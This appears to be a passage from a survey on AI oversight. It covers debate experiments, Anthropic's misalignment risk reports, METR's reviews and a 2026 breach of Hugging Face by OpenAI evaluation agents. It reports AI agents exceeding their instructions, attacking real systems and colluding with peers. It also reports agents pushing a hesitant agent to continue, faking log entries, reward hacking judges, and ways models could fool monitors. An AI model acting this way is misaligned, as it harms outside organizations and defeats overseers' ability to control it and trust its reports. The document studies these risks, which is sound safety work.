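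Even a complete debate can produce the wrong result if its judges make mistakes. Random mistakes should average out over training, but a model can learn to exploit systematic ones. Developers can measure how often judges go wrong by running trial debates on questions with known answers, such as questions in mathematics, but they have to assume that judges do as well on questions without known answers. The plan also uses AI models to imitate the human judges, so developers would need evidence that these models do so accurately and don't collude with the debaters.

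The next claim is that the model stays honest during deployment. Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training it on debates about its answers and actions, so that it faces the same incentives as it did before deployment. Developers would have to test whether the updates come often enough and reach every copy of the model. They could also mix research questions with known answers into its work and measure its error rate, though the model might recognize these as tests.

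Last, the setting has to tolerate the errors that remain. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst, that every error is deliberate sabotage, and argue that a successful sabotage would take many errors. Experts would have to estimate how many. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model takes 200 actions in a run, that 1% of its actions are bad, and that sabotage takes at least ten bad actions in one run. If the bad actions fall at random, this happens about once in 25,000 runs. But 100 runs would contain about 200 bad actions, and a model that concentrated them, ten to a run, could sabotage 20 of those runs. So a low average error rate is reassuring only if the model can't coordinate its errors across runs. Resetting the data center should make that harder, but Buhl and colleagues concede that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

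The whole argument applies only where a few errors can't do great harm, because some will get through. Even there, Buhl and colleagues judge it "not strong with current techniques." They suggest adding independent arguments based on behavior tests or a model's internals, since several flawed arguments together might make a decent case.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes safety cases for AI alignment more generally. In older industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers tend to write one to justify releasing a finished system. The criticism applies less to this sketch, because Buhl and colleagues wrote it before any such system existed and it shaped their institute's research plans.

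### Does debate help a weaker judge?

Early experiments on debate had mixed results. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found weak or no gains when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate may have helped in the first study more because debaters quoted useful passages than because judges got better at checking arguments.

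Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem. A strong model solved programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The researchers used consultancy as the baseline, in which the strong model defends its own answer without a critic. They scored judges on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones.

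Debate raised the score in three of five pairings of models. The gains were 14.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and a Gemini 3 Flash judge, 15.7 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an Opus 4.5 judge, and between 7.3 and 14.0 with two Qwen models, depending on the judge's instructions. The gains came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. Debate made no clear difference in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong. The judges also became less careful once they had a critic to read. One judge had checked the work itself in 67 to 82% of cases, but did so in 16 to 31% with a critic.

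One critique was as useful as a longer exchange. This reduces the compute debate needs, but it also means the experiment offers little support for the long chains of argument in Buhl and colleagues' plan. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) suggests that debate may not be the best format for the weakest judges. With one pair of models, having the two sides resolve their differences together beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judge, but did slightly worse than debate with stronger judges.

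Carro and colleagues tested human judges as well as AI ones. They chose their participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People who heard from only one adviser, who might be defending the wrong answer, went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. The 16-point gain from debate probably overstates its value, because guessing between two answers gives 50%, so people who started at 41.3% would have improved just by switching at random. Debate was still useful, since they ended nearly eight points above guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by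 their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, but that is still far less reliable than a safety case needs.

The style of an argument also affects human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a strong first impression. Verdicts moved toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average debate would probably show a smaller effect. But training debaters selects arguments in a similar way, because it reinforces whatever wins.

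### What happens when models train on debate

A judge who does well on a fixed set of debates may do badly once a model has learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, a problem called reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge saw only the solution in one version, while in the other it also saw an attack on the solution by a second copy of the model, which was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

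Without the critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as the judge gave it higher rewards. It had learned tricks such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without the critic and training on correct answers. The stability matters more than the two extra points because, on questions without known answers, a developer couldn't see accuracy falling and wouldn't know when to stop training.

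Debate worked only after the researchers limited how long critiques could be. In early trials without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques. The researchers think that unless developers restrict the debaters, debate training will probably teach them some way to trick the judge.

The results bear on two of Buhl and colleagues' claims. The researchers matched earlier versions of the debaters against later ones and found little clear improvement after about 40% of training. This suggests that training had converged, though possibly on less than optimal play. The critic was also dishonest. It learned to quibble over wording even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, and it invented quotations when the judge was weakened. Debate made the solutions more accurate without making the critic truthful, so a developer couldn't infer from good solutions that the same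 model would be honest in another role.

### Oversight across a growing gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the overseen model pulls ahead. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn a difference in skill into a probability of winning. If the overseer's rating in a particular game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

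p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Researchers had models of different strengths play four games, then compared each model's skill in each game with its general rating on a public site where people vote on models' answers. They used the trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model whose general rating was 400 points above the overseer's.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success | As models improve |
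|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group | 13.5% | Overseers gain more than opponents |
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% | Only judges gain |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% | Attackers gain more than overseers |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% | Only overseers gain |

Debate has the highest success rate, but at 51.7% it is barely better than chance and so provides almost no useful oversight. Success rates generally fall further as the gap grows, though debate's levels off near 50%.

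These estimates already allow for oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. For example, an overseer might have a 600-point advantage in a game against an opponent of equal general ability, with each point of general ability worth one point in the game. If the opponent's general ability is 800 points higher, a single check succeeds about 24% of the time. Splitting that gap into four stages of 200 points raises the overall success rate to 68%, because each stage succeeds about 91% of the time. Eight stages do slightly worse, at 65%, because there are more chances to fail. Without the overseer's advantage, a single check would succeed only 1% of the time, and adding stages would make success even less likely.

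The four success rates are rough guides because the models were following instructions to deceive, the games were simple, and the calculation treats the stages as independent. In reality, the stages would depend on each other, because a stronger model that passed its check by deception would become the next overseer.

### Checking the overseer

Tests and oversight depend on each other. When a test has no answer key, some form of oversight has to supply the grades, as when Anthropic used one Claude model to search another's transcripts for sandbagging. But to check whether an overseer grades well, researchers need questions with known answers. Elasky and colleagues recommend doing this check before anyone relies on debate, to see whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims.

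Oversight can also help correct the tests. While running debates on a set of programming problems, Elasky and colleagues noticed that some of the automatic tests didn't match the written task, and they built a corrected version.

The reasoning becomes circular on questions nobody can answer. A developer would trust the model's work because the overseer approved it, and trust the overseer because it did well on easier questions. To check whether that success carries over, the developer would need another grader for the hard questions. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) confirms that even judges from different model families share errors, so a second AI grader adds less than it seems to.

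Researchers can partly get around this circularity by deliberately using a weaker overseer. They can ask non-experts to judge questions that experts have already answered, or, as Kenton and colleagues did, take away a judge's ability to reason at length. These experiments show how well oversight works across a gap in ability when someone knows the answers, but they can't show that it would work the same way between people and a superhuman model.

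Planting mistakes creates test cases with known answers for almost any kind of work. For example, a red team can hide a flaw in a sound research paper and see whether the debate exposes it. But people can plant only the flaws they think of, and a misaligned model would choose flaws it expected the debate to miss.

Developers can also repeat some of the work independently. If 1% of the model's papers contained sabotage, and repeating the work always revealed it, a team would have to repeat about 300 randomly chosen papers for a 95% chance of finding a sabotaged one. At one to two weeks of human labor per paper, that would take roughly six to twelve person-years.

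## Adding up the evidence: Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Buhl and colleagues hoped that several flawed arguments might together make a decent case for a model's safety. Anthropic has tried to build such a case for models it already uses. Since October 2025 it has published risk reports, in which it estimates the danger from its models after taking their safeguards into account. The full risk reports, which began in February 2026, cover all of its models, including those only its staff can use, whereas a system card describes one model at its release.

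METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of these reports with access to material the public can't see.

### The harm that Anthropic considers

The full reports also cover chemical and biological weapons and the automation of research, but the section on misalignment draws on the widest range of evidence. In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic called this danger sabotage, meaning that a model with powerful access inside an organization tampers with the organization's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model that helps with safety research might distort the results so that developers trust a dangerous successor.

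Anthropic gives priority to cases in which sabotage by a model would raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more, for example from a hypothetical 2% to at least 3%. The company considers both the danger its models add to that from other developers' models and the danger if every developer had similar models and practices.

It describes eight ways the harm could happen. A model could quietly do poor work on safety research in general, or undermine one particular project. It could help later misaligned models by hiding backdoors in code or by poisoning their training data. It could copy its own weights to outside computers, or keep running inside Anthropic without permission. It could undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments through customers' use of it.

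The likelihood of serious sabotage depends on how people use the model. Anthropic would consider it very unlikely if models were unreliable at complex tasks and people closely reviewed their work, but highly plausible if models did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight.

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview changed the definition in two ways. It narrowed the definition by leaving out honest mistakes, whereas the February version had included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. It also broadened the definition by replacing "catastrophic" outcomes with "significantly harmful" ones, wording that Anthropic kept in August. The February and August ratings therefore don't quite measure the same thing.

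### From limits of ability to monitoring

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 to be very low but not fully negligible. They wrote the report as practice for obligations that Anthropic's rules might later impose. Their evidence came from capability tests, alignment audits, monitoring and experience with similar models.

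In the full text of the pilot, Anthropic (2025) found this evidence strongly reassuring about plans that would require a long series of reliable actions without detection, but less so about one-off actions. For example, a hypothetical model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete a harmful 20-step plan only about 12% of the time, even if nobody were looking for it, but would complete a one-step plan 90% of the time.

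By February 2026 the main model was Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic organized its argument around four claims:

- Experience with earlier models, and the behavior that training rewarded, gave little reason to expect dangerous goals.
- The alignment assessment found no dangerous goals that the model pursued consistently across situations.
- The model was unable to undermine that assessment.
- The model had limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, and limited ability to carry out long tasks.

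The second claim rests on alignment evaluations. The third and fourth concern the model's capabilities, which matter because a clean assessment is weak evidence if the model could fake it. Anthropic supported the third claim with tests of sabotage and steganography (hiding messages in ordinary text). It also used exercises with deliberately misaligned models and some interpretability research. It then added monitoring and security to the argument as protection in case the claims were wrong. Anthropic rated the risk very low but not negligible.

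Two months later, Mythos Preview was too capable for Anthropic to weigh the evidence as it had before. Anthropic acknowledged that the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions under assessment, so it could not rule any of them out on the grounds of limited access. The company also gave less weight to earlier models' good record, because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between previous releases. Researchers had earlier found that small changes to normal training didn't easily produce a subtly misaligned model, but their experiments used the much weaker Claude Sonnet 4.

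Anthropic therefore reorganized the argument around two questions. It used evidence about alignment to estimate how likely the model was to attempt something harmful, and evidence about monitoring and security to estimate how likely an attempt was to succeed.

A review of the training process now supported the first estimate. Before training, Anthropic looked for tasks that would accidentally reward cheating. It found and fixed many but missed some. A separate search for tasks that would reward power-seeking found none with high scores. During training, automated monitors checked the model's attempts for bad behavior.

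Such a review can catch misconduct that training rewards directly, as well as mild misconduct before it spreads to other situations. It is much less useful against habits left over from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, or against many harmless-looking examples that together teach something harmful. Anthropic expected these problems to be less severe at current levels of ability. The review would also miss innocent-looking training data that a model deliberately produced to cause harm, so the company had to rely on other evidence against that possibility.

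Anthropic rated the overall risk very low, but higher than for previous models. It admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing the model. It didn't think these errors posed significant risks at this level of ability, but wrote that the same standard would not be good enough for more capable models. Three days after publication, it clarified that a red team had tested one key component of the training monitor, not the whole system.

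### The August breakdown

Anthropic published its next full report on August 14, 2026. It covered the period up to July 15 and focused on Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that was slightly more capable overall. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the risk from misalignment into parts. In simplified notation, the expected harm that gets past the safeguards is

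R = K + P + C + O + D

The first three parts concern misalignment that arises by accident and causes harm in one of the eight ways described above. K is the harm from known misalignment. P is the harm from undiscovered severe misalignment that affects the model's behavior across a wide range of situations, which Anthropic calls pervasive. C is the harm from undiscovered severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. O covers harm by any other route, and D covers misalignment that a person or another model deliberately engineered.

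K, P and C are each a product of three factors:

(chance that the misalignment exists) × (harm if nothing stopped it) × (chance that safeguards fail)

Anthropic rates the expected harm from already observed misalignment as low because the models seemed to be trying to finish their tasks, and it thinks its safeguards would probably stop the worst outcomes. It considers undiscovered pervasive misalignment very unlikely, but is less confident that the safeguards would stop it. It also rates the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment as low and thinks the safeguards would probably work against it.

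The arguments about O and D have less support. Anthropic considers O small mainly because it thought carefully and found no other serious routes, which is weak evidence about routes nobody has imagined. It considers D small because planting a capable backdoor undetected would be hard and few people would have a motive.

Anthropic rates the factors in words, so the numbers below are invented. They measure harm on a scale where 1 is a full catastrophe, and they leave out O and D.

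| Misalignment | Chance it exists | Harm if nothing stopped it | Chance safeguards fail | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0020 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0002 |
| Total | | | | 0.0023 |

Pervasive misalignment contributes almost nine tenths of the total, although it is the least likely of the three. Doubling its chance would raise the total to 0.0043, while doubling the harm from known misalignment would raise it only to 0.0024. With these numbers, the conclusion depends mostly on how sure Anthropic can be that the chance of pervasive misalignment is as low as 1%.

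Anthropic concludes that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" by combining four weaker arguments. It thinks its experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each suggest that such misalignment is unlikely. It also thinks that deliberate attempts to train misaligned models and a review of the actual training process each suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone starts with even odds that the model is pervasively misaligned. If the two stronger arguments each cut the odds to a fifth, and the two weaker ones each halve them, the odds fall to 1 to 100, or about the 1% in the table. But multiplying the effects assumes that the arguments are independent.

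At least two of them, good conduct by earlier models and a clean assessment of the current one, are reassuring only if a misaligned model would have revealed its misalignment. Anthropic defends this assumption in its first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company relies on).

If that claim were wrong, the two stronger arguments would lose their force. The two weaker ones would still cut the odds to 1 to 4, which is a 20% chance of pervasive misalignment. The safeguards would also be less reliable, because a model that could fool its testers might also fool its monitors. If the chance that safeguards fail rose to 0.8 for pervasive misalignment and to 0.5 for the other two kinds, the total would be 0.0815, about 35 times the original figure. Even if the claim had only a 10% chance of being wrong,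 that case would account for about four fifths of the overall risk.

A model's ability to hide could therefore cause both halves of the case to fail. Shah and colleagues expected the argument from inability to stop holding, but Anthropic still needs a narrower version of it. The company no longer has to show that its models couldn't do serious harm, but it does have to show that they couldn't conceal the intention to do so.

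In April, Anthropic tested this by measuring how well Mythos Preview could reason without writing its thoughts down, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively. A model with strong covert capabilities might deliberately underperform on capability tests like these. Anthropic's best answer is that ability usually grows in stages, so a model learning to hide its goals would probably make mistakes first, and someone would notice. The company thought it very unlikely that models up to Opus 4.6 could have avoided all such mistakes. This answer is less convincing after a large jump in ability, and in August Anthropic listed sudden changes as one of the main limits of its argument.

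### Monitoring and its gaps

Much of Anthropic's monitoring inside the company happens after the fact, when automated systems review what its models have done. Other safeguards can stop an action before it takes effect. They include isolated environments, security around the model weights, code review and, in some places, classifiers that block actions.

Anthropic doesn't claim that the monitors see everything. For harm that staff could undo, it reasons that a misaligned model would probably try more than once, that many of the attempts would happen where monitors could see them, and that the monitors would probably catch at least one. Staff could then find and repair the damage. If monitors cover a share c of the attempts and catch a share d of those, the chance of catching at least one of n attempts is

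1 − (1 − c × d)ⁿ

If c and d were both 0.8, monitors would catch a single attempt 64% of the time and at least one of three attempts about 95% of the time. These figures assume the attempts fall at random across monitored and unmonitored places. A model that knew which places were unmonitored could make every attempt there.

The reasoning also doesn't apply to harm that staff can't undo. If a model copies its weights to an outside computer, catching a second attempt doesn't help. Anthropic treats such cases separately and argues that its safeguards would probably stop them before they caused serious harm.

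In one case that thezvi picks out from the August report, agents with sensitive access ran without monitoring. Anthropic had already said in April that it hoped to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring.

### Why the rating rose

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from very low to low. Several incidents had come to light in which AI agents broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. The company wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support a rating of very low, so the change partly reflects lower confidence in the argument.

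In assessing the chance of pervasive misalignment, Anthropic had argued that severe misalignment was unlikely to arise unless somebody trained for it, and that it would be easy to notice. The company became less confident about this after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The higher rating followed an earlier increase in April, when the company placed the risk above that of earlier models but still labeled it "very low."

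When Anthropic judged in August that known misalignment would do little harm, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts from a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 exceeded its instructions and affected real people and organizations. Its judgment therefore left out some of the most serious known misbehavior. Anthropic published its own study of the transcripts ten weeks later, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

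Anthropic also acknowledged that its models might recognize tests more often than it believed, and that misalignment that appears only in some contexts might be harder to find and more harmful than it expected. Either problem would affect the parts of the calculation that nobody can observe directly.

### What METR found in its reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports five times. Its access varied greatly, and so did its conclusions.

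| Date | Subject | What METR could see | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on Claude Opus 4 | Unredacted drafts and other material | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other material | Doubted how much misbehavior the alignment assessment would reveal |
| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | Additional nonpublic material | The report didn't adequately support its conclusion |
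| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report | Agreed that the risk was low but questioned the method |
| November 2026 | Automated research, August report | A private version and extensive internal data | Agreed that the risk was low, but a warning threshold may have passed |

For the first of these, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had more access than in any of its earlier evaluations. It saw the drafts with and without redactions, so it could compare Anthropic's public case with the full case, which no outside reader could do.

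In March, METR reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, but criticized the rigor of some of the analysis. When announcing the review, METR (2026) said the main disagreement was about the alignment assessment's sensitivity, which is the chance that a test detects a problem that is really there. METR worried that evaluation awareness had lowered it.

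This doubt concerns the most important number in the earlier calculation. Suppose evaluation awareness weakened the alignment assessment, so that it only halved the odds of pervasive misalignment instead of cutting them to a fifth. The chance of pervasive misalignment would rise from about 1% to 2.4%, and the total risk would more than double. The risk might still count as "very low," but by a smaller margin.

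METR was harsher about the February section on automated research, where Anthropic argued that its models were far from able to automate research and so posed very little risk of dangerously rapid progress. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR was criticizing the argument, and the conclusion could still be true. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public report afterwards, and it also reviewed a revised version of the sabotage report, so outside review seems to have affected the text.

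*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the August argument about misalignment. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. In his October newsletter, thezvi wrote in the heading for the review that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. METR's agreement adds limited assurance, since the reviewers had no separate evidence to check Anthropic's account against.

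METR had far better access for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026). It agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In August, Anthropic had concluded that AI had not yet met the standard in its policy, which is doubling the pace of progress compared with the time before AI assistance.

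A longer METR study published the same day shows why such a threshold is hard to read. METR analyzed Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, but its range of 1.3 to 3 times includes values below and above a doubling. The study also covered months after the July cutoff. The result is as unclear as the biological tests of Claude Opus 4, so whether the threshold counts as crossed again depends on who has the burden of proof.

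### METR's own assessment of four companies

Anthropic wrote its reports about its own models, and METR mostly commented on them. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to make its own assessment of AI agents the companies were using internally between February 16 and March 16. METR called the exercise a pilot.

METR focused on rogue deployments, in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. It asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start one. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a third-party summary, METR concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. It did not think they could make one highly robust, so the companies would probably have been able to shut it down.

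The same summary gives some of the evidence. Agents could complete tasks that take a person two days or more, the limit of what METR's tests can measure. In a test of subverting safeguards, they scored about 72%, compared with about 90% for human experts. Of their successes on hard tasks, 16% involved cheating. METR also analyzed 44 documented incidents of misalignment. In artificial scenarios, monitors caught more than 80% of the bad behavior.

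METR found no long-term power-seeking goals in any of the companies' models, either in training or in real use. But URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a second summary from the same site, adds that the monitoring had predictable gaps and that developers might have fitted their detection methods too closely to the problems they already knew about. As with Anthropic's first claim, how reassuring this finding is depends on how good the search was.

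METR also tested some safeguards directly. According to METR's *Updates* (2026), one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In a June progress report, METR (2026) wrote that the researcher, playing an AI model, disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. But monitors that also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR therefore thought such an attack would be very hard for current models.

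That conclusion depends on models having to write down their plans where a monitor can read them. A model that could plan an attack without doing so would be in much the same position as the researcher. Anthropic's case depends on this same limitation in models, so METR's test confirms how important the limitation is but doesn't show how long it will last.

METR's finding and Anthropic's "very low" rating from the same months are compatible. An agent might start a small rogue deployment that someone soon shut down, without making a global catastrophe much more likely. Still, the finding makes it harder to argue that agents are safe because they can't start a rogue deployment. If they plausibly could, safety depends more on whether they would try and whether someone would stop them.

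The largest omission in METR's assessment was indirect undermining of human control, which seems to exclude much of the harm described in Anthropic's reports, such as a model quietly doing poor safety research or poisoning a successor's training data. The assessment also covered only one month, before any of the four companies' agents was known to have attacked Hugging Face. Its advantage is that it covers several companies, so readers can learn whether a weakness is limited to one developer.

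### What an outside review adds

A reviewer who sees only the developer's report can find gaps in the reasoning but is unlikely to discover facts the developer left out. The October review had this limitation. METR's list of its reviews also shows none that covered the sections on biological weapons, so its agreement about misalignment offered no protection against errors like the missing classifiers.

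Preparing material for outside reviewers can turn up new facts. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems, and found three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that while Anthropic staff were collecting material for METR, they found a set of transcripts that this search had missed, which included a fourth incident. Anthropic might not have looked there if it hadn't promised to share the material.

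Outsiders can also interpret the same evidence differently. Anthropic has an interest in finding its models below a threshold, since crossing one can bring extra duties or bad publicity. For this reason, METR's view that a warning threshold might already have been crossed is useful, even though the evidence came from Anthropic.

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that companies give it access to models and free use of them, which it needs for its research. Because METR relies on companies' goodwill for future access, it has a reason to soften its criticism. Its sharp verdict in May suggests that this hasn't kept it from criticizing Anthropic, though we can't know what it would have written with a legal right to the same access.

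Redactions limit what the public can learn from METR's reviews. In November, Anthropic could redact nonpublic information from METR's work, while METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as saying that the redactions removed some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up AI development too.

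McCandlish's second reason is serious, because publishing a recipe for faster progress could increase the danger that METR was measuring. But withholding it means the public has to trust METR's word instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement if METR saw enough and was free to disagree, which readers can partly judge from its statements about access and redactions.

In October 2026, Anthropic went further and gave METR researchers the same access as employees, so that they could look for evidence themselves. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes security specialists on the change. John Strand called it the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Both work for security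 companies, but Krell's point about numbers is hard to dismiss. Unlike the October reviewers, the six can choose which questions to pursue, but they will have to leave most of the company's work unexamined.

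## Evaluations that caused harm: the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents

The incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating in August 2026 happened during tests of AI agents' hacking skills. Some agents attacked real organizations while trying to complete artificial exercises. In the largest case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

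### The breach of July 2026

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI says in its technical report on the breach that it runs such tests before releasing a model to decide which safeguards the model needs. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

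The problems began two months earlier, during training. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note for other agents on an internal service meant only for installing software. Other agents found notes like this and began to answer them. By May 26, some agents also had internet access that OpenAI had not given them. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access around then. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.

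A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the service. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, so they rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and events then moved quickly:

- **July 8:** Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.
- **July 10:** An agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that were publicly exposed online, and posted them for the others.
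- **July 11 to 13:** Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it didn't know who was responsible.
- **July 19:** OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity in the company's own research systems, which agents were also attacking.
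- **July 20:** OpenAI found stolen credentials that matched the ones Hugging Face had lost, and told Hugging Face.
- **July 21:** OpenAI disclosed its role publicly.

OpenAI therefore took 11 days to notice that its agents were on the internet again, and its alert came three days after Hugging Face announced the attack. Hugging Face had already reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

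### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 8 and 13. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI control.

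Many of the agents had exercises that nobody could solve in the intended way. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise without exploiting the specified flaw. But they had also read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated grader would check how they got the flag. The investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find records of other runs there, which might reveal how the grader worked.

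OpenAI's grader didn't check how an agent got the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents' actions didn't improve their scores.

OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. If that was their goal, better protection of the answers might have removed their reason to attack. It would have helped less if they were trying to learn about the grader, since they already had the flags.

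Impossible exercises were central in either case. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board, and OpenAI had given some agents far larger budgets than its products allow.

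The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw, and Wijk and colleagues report that they recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. Some did so because they thought the group's research on cheating would be useful, and because they tended to help their peers. One agent wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

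Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked entries, such as a false result for a command. The fakes that investigators found were small, obvious tests, and in their written reasoning the agents discussed fooling the grader rather than people. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the investigators' findings unless OpenAI gave them different logs from those.

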